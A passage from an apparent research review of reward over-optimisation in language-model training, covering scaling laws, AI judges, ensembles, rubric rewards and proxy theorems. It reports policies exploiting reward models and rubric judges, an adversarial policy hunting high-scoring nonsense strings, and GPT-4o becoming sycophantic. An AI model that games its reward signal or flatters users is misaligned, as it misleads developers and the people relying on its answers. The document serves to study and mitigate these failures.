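| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
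| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, the first sixteen samples bring nearly four-fifths of the possible gain. The gain peaks at 1,400 samples, and continuing to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. Best-of-n therefore over-optimises so slowly that cost would stop a developer long before the harm became large. The peak is also very sensitive to β. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would move to 200 billion samples, more than anyone will ever draw for one prompt.

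The sample counts assume that the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit and that the true divergence can be lower, so 1,400 is the smallest number of samples that could reach 6.25 nats. For example, a model with only two equally likely answers can move at most 0.69 nats from where it started, however many samples it draws. The formula is accurate when any particular answer is very unlikely to come up twice, which is usually true of long answers.

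Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000, which was a fair test of the formula. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra parameter.

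An imperfect proxy need not produce this hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that as the number of samples grows, the true objective can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They compare the second case to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Which pattern a system follows depends on where the proxy's errors lie. If they are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, stronger selection picks more answers that the proxy has misjudged.

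### What the pretrained policies did and did not prevent

All of these policies over-optimised despite having learned from a large body of human writing. This refutes the broadest form of the breadth argument, that a model which has absorbed many human values cannot be over-optimised. It is weaker evidence against the narrower forms, because the policy's values have little opportunity to affect the outcome under either method of optimisation.

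Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy, so the policy's values affect the result only through the answers it is likely to write. Sampling this way can make any kind of output at most n times as likely as before. If a model would write something monstrous once in a billion answers, the answer chosen from 1,400 samples will be monstrous at most about once in 700,000 times. A policy that writes varied, decent answers therefore limits the damage from best-of-n, although the reward model can still pick a worse answer over a better one.

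Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Each step changes the policy that the previous step produced, so an output that was very rare can become common if it keeps scoring well. The original policy affects which outputs are sampled early in training, but the score determines which become more common.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and found that the larger one over-optimised about as much as the smaller. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same too. The larger policy had presumably learned more about what people value, so this suggests that broader knowledge doesn't reduce over-optimisation. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the models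 were small by current standards.

In these experiments, the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, did not improve the policy's gold score at any given distance from its starting point. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only developers who know roughly where the gold score peaks, and outside the laboratory they have no gold model to measure it with.

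Improving the proxy helped much more. As the proxies grew, β shrank smoothly, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. This is what the knowledge version predicts if the knowledge is in the scorer rather than the policy. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons brought no improvement over one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

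### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known way of doing this, they train the policy directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. One might hope that without a reward model there would be nothing to exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained to summarise Reddit posts using 92,000 pairs of summaries, three direct alignment algorithms and seven settings for how far the policy could move. The stand-in for the true objective was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person. This win rate rose and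 then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well, though a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about equally well. Many of the runs with looser limits peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

This happens because the comparisons cover a tiny part of what a model could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. A policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged, satisfies the training objective just as well as one that splits its probability evenly between the first two. Real prompts have vastly more unjudged answers, and nothing in the objective itself keeps probability from moving to them. In a small artificial environment, Rafailov and colleagues found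 that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

They also tried correcting for the well-known tendency of these methods to reward length. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse. After developers fix a known flaw, the policy can still exploit others.

In this study the larger policies did resist over-optimisation better. The smallest showed it almost immediately, and with one version of the method the largest showed little or none. But in direct preference optimisation the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger scorer. The result may therefore be just another case of better scorers allowing more optimisation, rather than support for the breadth argument.

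### Whether more accurate judges are safer

The newest reward models are language models that compare two answers and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning at length. They have far more knowledge of human preferences than GPT-3 had, so they are a better test of the knowledge version. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such models as judges to train policies for creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. The proxy judges had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, and some reasoned before giving a verdict while others answered at once.

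At every size, the judges that reason agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answer immediately produced the policy with the higher peak. Even among reasoning judges, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version of itself that was 82.3% accurate. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the lower peaks. Even so, accuracy on human-written stories was a poor guide to how reliable a judge would remain when a policy was trained to raise its scores.

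In one of their runs, the policy's rating from its proxy judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. According to the proxy's ratings, the later policy would beat the earlier one about 72% of the time, but according to the gold judge's ratings, it would lose about 85% of the time.

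Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy, which agrees with the finding from 2022. Larger policies peaked earlier when trained with reasoning judges. The policy with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak, but around step 130, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. These results are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, and each line comes from a single run, so they do not overturn the earlier result that policy size made no difference. Still, the studies together give no sign that a policy becomes harder to over-optimise merely because it is larger and knows more.

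Developers can also retrain the reward model as the policy trains, using new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if α and β stay the same from round to round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. The second round should therefore help most, and each later one less. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using small models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation,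 while those that restarted from the original model were more reliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) examines another remedy, combining several reward models.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

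√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities limits how much a policy can gain. If the policy stays close to its starting point, it cannot gain much, however good its reward model is. Even when it is free to move a long way, its gain cannot exceed what the comparisons support.

The derivation assumes a simplified world in which the true quality of every possible response is drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others, so the best estimate of any other response's quality is the average. Even someone who knew the true quality of every compared response could do no better than choose the best of those 2M. High values quickly become rare in a normal distribution, so the best of m random draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. The best of a thousand draws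 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above.

This argument gives the full upper limit on the gain,

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The K in the formula comes from a separate fact. If a policy starts with no information about quality, moving it by K nats can raise the average quality of its responses by at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the limit, so the limit is not merely a loose bound.

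The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Beyond a divergence of about log M, the comparisons provide no further guidance, and the policy can raise its proxy score only by exploiting predictions that the data do not support. To double the divergence that the data support, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. For best-of-n, whose divergence is roughly log n − 1, the number of samples worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

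To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model with 70 billion. The prompts came from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest gold score that any n achieved. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the smallest proxy, and for between 97% and 99% for the larger ones. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √M accounted for 80% of the variation, and growth in proportion to M for 57%.

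The case for some kind of logarithmic growth is therefore strong, but the case for the square root in particular is weaker. A curve in plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation with the smallest proxy, and it fitted marginally better than the square root when Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise to the labels. With noise, the square-root curve accounted for about 95% to 96% of the variation across the settings they report. Each fit uses only ten proxies, and √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart over this range. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts. The smallest covered only two, and part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The researchers selected or reweighted responses that an existing model had written, rather than training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences and real policy training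 to later work.

The rule also describes only the height of the peak. It limits how much good a reward model can do and suggests when to stop optimising, but it does not predict how much harm further optimisation would do. It is consistent with a score that levels off after the peak or one that collapses.

### Between a bad answer and a catastrophe

The failures in these experiments were all pieces of text, and another model scored how bad they were, so the measurements are uncertain in both directions. A gold model's scores can fail to reflect a decline that people would notice. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the policy at its gold-rated peak opened with the same line, which few readers would accept from the best version of a creative writer. The scores can also show differences that another judge's scores would not. When Raychev and colleagues used a different,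 larger model to compare the best policies from their two kinds of judge, its choice matched the gold judge's usual choice in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

The prompts were also fixed, so the policies could not influence what they were asked next, and they had no tools or memory of earlier answers. A story with a stale opening line is a negligible loss on the scale from baseline value to orthogonal value. The fitted curves are reliable only near the range of the data, so they do not show that heavier optimisation would cause a catastrophic loss, even though the formulas imply a loss that grows without limit as d increases and Gao and colleagues describe it in those terms. Best-of-n can never do worse than the worst answers the starting policy would write. How steep the fall becomes under much heavier optimisation depends partly on how common extreme scoring errors are.

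A more basic difficulty is that these policies became worse at their work. A model that answers "a tornado" to a riddle about a sponge has lost some of its competence and would be poorly equipped to transform the world. For over-optimisation to be catastrophic, a system would have to stay capable while moving away from what people want. A reward model that scores single answers puts little pressure on a policy to become that kind of system. Training that rewards the completion of long tasks creates much more pressure, because a model can raise its score by becoming more capable and exploiting the measure at the same time.

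## Whether combining many objectives prevents one from winning out

A reward model outputs a single number, so it is hard to see which values a policy gave up as it over-optimised. An objective with visible parts gives a cleaner test of the breadth argument, because researchers can leave one part out, or change how the parts combine, and work out what a strong optimiser would do. The number of parts matters less than whether the remaining values can make up for a missing one and how the objective trades its parts against each other.

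### What happens to values the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

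Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the earlier state could not have been final. This holds regardless of the number of attributes, so a proxy that includes 99 out of 100 still drives the last one to its floor.

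That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. If the set is not compact for some level, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

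Diminishing returns are one way to meet the requirement. It is met if total value and total resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, if the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and if each unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. As the robot shifts resources to the attributes it pursues, the gains there then keep shrinking, but the losses in other attributes do not.

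Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they can easily measure only revenue. The users and designers together eventually end up worse off than they began, no matter which two of the four the proxy includes.

### One unit of resource and three goods

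The outcome depends heavily on the floor and on how values combine, as a small example shows. Suppose people divide one unit of resource among three goods, and true value is the sum of the square roots of the three shares. Square roots give diminishing returns, because quadrupling a good's share only doubles its contribution. The shares start at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for a true value of 1.53. The proxy omits only the third good, so an optimiser moves resource from it to the other two in equal amounts.

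At first this helps, because the third good had more than its best share. True value rises to its maximum of 1.73 when each good has a third of the resource, then falls to 1.41 when the third good has nothing. The gold scores in the reward-model experiments rose and fell in much the same way. Most of the loss comes near the end. True value is still 1.66 when the third good has a tenth of the resource, and it drops below its starting level only when that share is under about 1.5%. An optimiser that stopped a little before the third good reached zero would therefore do no harm here.

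Omitting one good from the proxy reduces true value by less when there are more goods. With ten goods, nine of them in the proxy, true value ends at 3.00, about 5% below the best possible 3.16. With 99 of 100 goods in the proxy, the loss is about 0.5%. The goods can substitute for one another, so nine well-supplied goods nearly make up for a missing tenth.

Suppose instead that true value is the product of the ten shares. If the proxy omits one good and that good gets no share, the product is zero, however many other goods the proxy includes. Leaving the tenth good with 1% of the resource and dividing the rest equally still cuts the product by 76% compared with an equal split among all ten. Human welfare works partly this way, since no amount of music or friendship makes up for having no air to breathe.

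A proxy can also be wrong when it includes every good. The table shows how much true value is lost, compared with the best division of the resource among ten goods, when an optimiser fully maximises each of three faulty proxies. In the second row, the proxy differs from true value only in one good's weight. When true value is a product, this means the proxy raises that good's share to the power of one half.

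| Fault in the proxy | Loss if true value is a sum of square roots | Loss if true value is a product |
|---|---|---|
| Omits one good | 5% | 100% |
| Gives one good half its proper weight | 1% | 16% |
| Adds up the shares, counting one good slightly more than the others | 68% | 100% |

The second row supports the breadth argument. An optimiser that has every value but gives one half its proper weight does modest damage, even when every good is essential, because its own score would also collapse if any good ran out. Yudkowsky's claim that slightly wrong values are ruinous does not hold in this small model, although a powerful optimiser would search far more options than ten shares of one resource.

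The third row is much less reassuring. A linear proxy, which adds up the shares with no diminishing returns, includes every good, but optimising it puts the whole resource into the one good with a slight edge. With three goods this leaves a true value of 1.00 out of a possible 1.73, and with ten it leaves 1.00 out of 3.16, so the proportional loss grows with the number of goods. Including many values in the objective protects people when those values can substitute for one another and the objective has diminishing returns in each. It fails when an omitted value is essential, or when the objective includes every value but adds them up without diminishing returns.

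### When maximising a proxy is worse than doing nothing

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but doubts that compactness is the right condition for harm. In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of two goods, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only x moves the world from x = 2, y = 2, worth 4, to x = 4.25, y = 0, worth about 4.25. The compactness condition holds, yet people end up slightly better off because y cannot fall below zero. The condition also excludes every true objective that has a worst possible level, and proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

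Neth proposes two conditions instead. "Minimal Balance" holds if every feasible state with the highest true value keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though the result may still be better than today's state. The stronger condition, "Actual Balance", holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

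The three-goods example meets both conditions from its original starting point, which was worth 1.53, because no division that gives the third good nothing is worth more than 1.41. If the shares had started at 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, worth 1.35, Actual Balance would fail and full optimisation would be an improvement. The real world probably resembles the first case more than the second, because people have already put effort into most of the things they value.

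Actual Balance is close to the earlier test for harm, which asks whether an agent performs below baseline value, but it does not measure how far below. Ten equally supplied goods meet the condition whether true value is the sum of their square roots or their product, but the loss is 5% with the sum and total with the product. For the harm to be catastrophic, the omitted value would have to be essential or able to fall very low, the system would need control over the resources that sustain it, and optimisation would have to continue almost to the end. Neth points out that the theorem concerns only what happens in the long run, not how quickly, and that other influences on the world may keep an omitted attribute above its minimum, though it would be unwise to count on them.

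Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid this result in theory. First, if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true value does. Second, people can keep replacing the proxy with one built from the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource. This works if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Neth objects that both remedies require people to keep track of every attribute, when they used a proxy because some attributes were difficult to measure. A language model that knows what people value might help by noticing attributes that nobody thought to measure. This benefit of breadth would depend on the model's judgement remaining reliable under optimisation, which the experiments with AI judges give reason to doubt.

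### Several reward models for the same objective

To broaden the training signal, developers often train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that a policy cannot exploit flaws in all of them at once.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports tests with groups of five reward models. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting settings and the order of the data. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. In some experiments they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human judges disagree at about that rate.

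In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the lowest score from several reward models or penalising their disagreement prevented over-optimisation. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Simple averaging still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, since one badly mistaken model can pull the average up. In reinforcement learning without a penalty on KL divergence, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty removed the rest without noticeably lowering performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which did lower its performance.

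These results depend on the reward models making different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining gave their top scores to different answers out of the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining were much more likely to overrate the same answers, so groups with varied pretraining resisted over-optimisation better.

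Some errors persisted even with varied groups of reward models. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats. In each case, every reward model in the group rewarded the flaw. Averaging five scores cuts the spread of their independent errors by 55%, but it does not reduce any error they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a group of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that the true objective would produce, but a group with a common bias leads to a policy that fits the bias.

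Five reward models trained on the same comparisons all measure the same preferences, so a value left out of the comparisons is missing from all five. An ensemble of reward models therefore covers less than its size suggests.

### Rewards with many different parts

A closer test of breadth is to combine rewards that measure different things. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) built a reward from simple, visible features and checked it against a gold reward model with 34 billion parameters. When they rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily. Across evaluations during training, the correlation between the proxy and gold scores was −0.77. Multiplying the length reward by a penalty for repetition raised the correlation to 0.52, and adding relevance to the question raised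 it to 0.96. Each addition removed a way to raise the proxy score without improving the response, as the breadth argument would predict.

The gold reward model had omissions too. On a second dataset, policies trained on the three-part reward beat a reference model's answers 41.5% of the time, up from 23.2%, but their score on a separate test of following precise instructions fell from 34.9 to 22.6. Training directly on the gold reward model raised the win rate to 44.0% but lowered the instruction score to 17.3. Kim and Seo restored the instruction score to 34.9 by rewarding length only for open-ended questions and rewarding agreement with a reference answer for the rest, though the win rate was somewhat lower. In their final design, multiplying the parts of the reward also worked better than adding them.

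Another option is to limit each component of the objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, proposed by Moskovitz and colleagues in 2023, that prevents the policy from pushing any component past the point where its score stops being useful, while keeping the policy close to its starting model. In the three-goods example, if each included good were limited to one third, the optimiser would gain nothing by taking the last third from the omitted good.

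To set such limits, developers need to know where each component stops being useful. Dai and colleagues also object that the method keeps the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is reliable. In their experiments, a reward model agreed with the gold model about 76% of the time on responses whose tokens resembled its training data, but only 58% on other responses. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during training. They prefer to penalise unfamiliar tokens directly. This prevents errors from unfamiliar text but cannot supply a value the reward model never learned.

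The broadest rewards in current use are rubrics, which are checklists each written for one prompt. A judge model checks a response against each item, and most developers then add up the points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three leading models from different companies.

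With a weak judge, the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in the medical training, all three leading models rejected 39% of the items the judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But better judging didn't make the answers better overall. The leading models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

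On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. A likely reason is that about 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded a response for including something and less than 9% penalised faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it might ramble or mislead. Conciseness behaved like an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with the reader's attention as the limited resource. The evidence that the imbalance in the rubrics caused these changes is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once.

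*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the damage to adding the scores for many criteria together. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured two scores out of 100. Coverage, based on detailed checklists like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, based on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

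When the reward is a sum of scores, a reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and the reminder is far easier to produce. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to measure how different changes affected the reward. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

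The researchers then sorted the same criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. This in effect multiplied the items within each group, so many easy points could no longer make up for missing an essential one. Appropriateness ended at 34.9. A fuller version, with rewritten groups and explicit conditions for failure, reached 36.8 and had better coverage than the summed reward. Both appropriateness scores were still far below the starting model's 54.1.

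The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the reward still adding the groups' scores together. But when they merged everything into a single group, which left no group scores to add, appropriateness was still only 36.9. This suggests that some of the loss comes from values missing from the checklist, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue, and changing how the listed items combine cannot restore those.

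The harm also varied by domain. Summed rubrics lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Training the medical model to imitate good answers from the same rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Imitation can pass on values that nobody listed, because a good answer already balances them. That supports the first premise of the breadth argument. But optimising a summed reward can quickly undo this balance, as most of the collapse took place within the first 50 training steps.

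Another recent remedy is to score a random selection of the criteria at each stage of training, so that a policy cannot rely on the same easy points every time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes this after finding that, under rubric rewards, performance on tasks unlike those in training rises and then falls, as in other cases of over-optimisation. Random selection may make a listed value harder to trade away, but it does not add values missing from the rubric.

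### How a new signal made GPT-4o sycophantic

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows the same problem in a released product. According to OpenAI, adding a signal from users' ratings weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI had broadened the reward to include something it had good reason to care about, and the model became worse. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while users' ratings score it 1.5 points above. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.25 points. At a weight of 0.75, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.125 points. Reinforcement learning keeps making the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely, even when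 the margin is this small, so a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about flatterers and the harm they do, but this did not prevent the model from becoming sycophantic. This is strong evidence that values in a mixture do not automatically hold each other in check. One value may have been mainly responsible for preventing a particular fault, and a new training signal can cancel its effect even if nobody removes it. Developers therefore have to test a new signal together with all the others, because its effect depends on what it offsets.

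## How scoring errors and distance from the starting model decide the damage

Developers cannot find every flaw in a reward before training starts, so they also try to stop the policy from moving far enough to exploit the flaws they missed. They usually do this by penalising KL divergence from the starting model. If that model learned varied and mostly decent behaviour from human writing, keeping the policy close to it should preserve most of that behaviour. How well this works depends on how large the reward's rarest errors are and how much harm a rare action can do.

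### How a tiny change can earn a huge score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats an output's proxy score as its true value plus an error. When a developer maximises the average score minus a multiple of the KL divergence, the outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare. The error is light-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as an exponential such as e^−x, and heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, under the heavy-tailed power law 1/x², doubling x only divides the probability by four.

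Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. For any target score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within that divergence while being no more useful than the starting model.

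For example, suppose a reward model overrates one answer by 1,000,000 points. If the policy gives that answer with probability 0.001, the average score rises by 1,000. Raising an answer's probability from q to a much larger but still small α adds about α log(α/q) nats of KL divergence from the starting model. Under the power law, q is 10^−12 and the added divergence is 0.001 × log(10^9), or about 0.02 nats. Under the exponential tail, q is e^−1,000,000 and the added divergence is about 1,000 nats.

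Now suppose the answer is overrated by a billion points and the policy gives it once in a million times. The average score again rises by 1,000. Under the exponential tail, the KL divergence is still about 1,000 nats, but under the power law it falls to about 0.00003 nats. A stricter limit on KL divergence therefore doesn't prevent the problem, because a policy can stay within the limit by exploiting a larger error less often.

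Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", but they mean only that the policy ends up about as useful, on average, as the model it started from. An error that is independent of true value cannot make the policy worse than that on average, because selecting for the error neither raises nor lowers true value. A disaster would require the overrated output itself to be extremely harmful.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training would have to find the overrated answer, and ordinary sampling might never produce an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence will more likely both keep growing, which may let true value grow too. They expect the failure mainly when developers keep the divergence fixed, or when extra score brings less and less benefit. They also prove similar results for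 optimisation that accepts only outputs scoring above a rising threshold.

### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama's chance of writing it was about e^−1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points on average and diverge from Llama by 13 nats.

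Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores closely follows a truncated normal distribution across various prompts and models. In *BEACON* (2025), scores from a Nemotron reward model were also roughly normal, and the occasional outliers were low scores, which a policy cannot exploit.

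Such measurements are easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated a tail index for the toxicity scores of text from four language models. The index is zero for an exponential tail and higher for heavier ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the earlier difference was due to chance. The high values were also misleading, because toxicity scores cannot exceed 1 and had clustered near that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits, all four tails looked light.

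Zhou's corrections made the tails look lighter, so they give no reason to suspect that reward models have heavy tails. But a sample of 16,000 texts provides very little evidence about errors that occur once in a trillion outputs.

Training can also find extreme scores that ordinary text never reaches. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with token strings that did not have to make sense. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a second reward model's ratings rose and then fell. They also tried a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in any particular output's probability much more heavily. This kept the tail lighter, and the second model's ratings levelled off instead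 of falling.

### Why a light tail is not enough

Gao and colleagues' policies over-optimised, although open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's error is not independent of the true value. The OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. Outcomes within one standard deviation of the average are scored with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. But under very strict selection, nearly all the selected outcomes are mediocre ones with lucky scores, so true value levels off at no more than 1. If every outcome had errors of that size, true value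 would keep rising with the score. Scoring the best outcomes more accurately makes selection worse because they no longer get lucky scores too.

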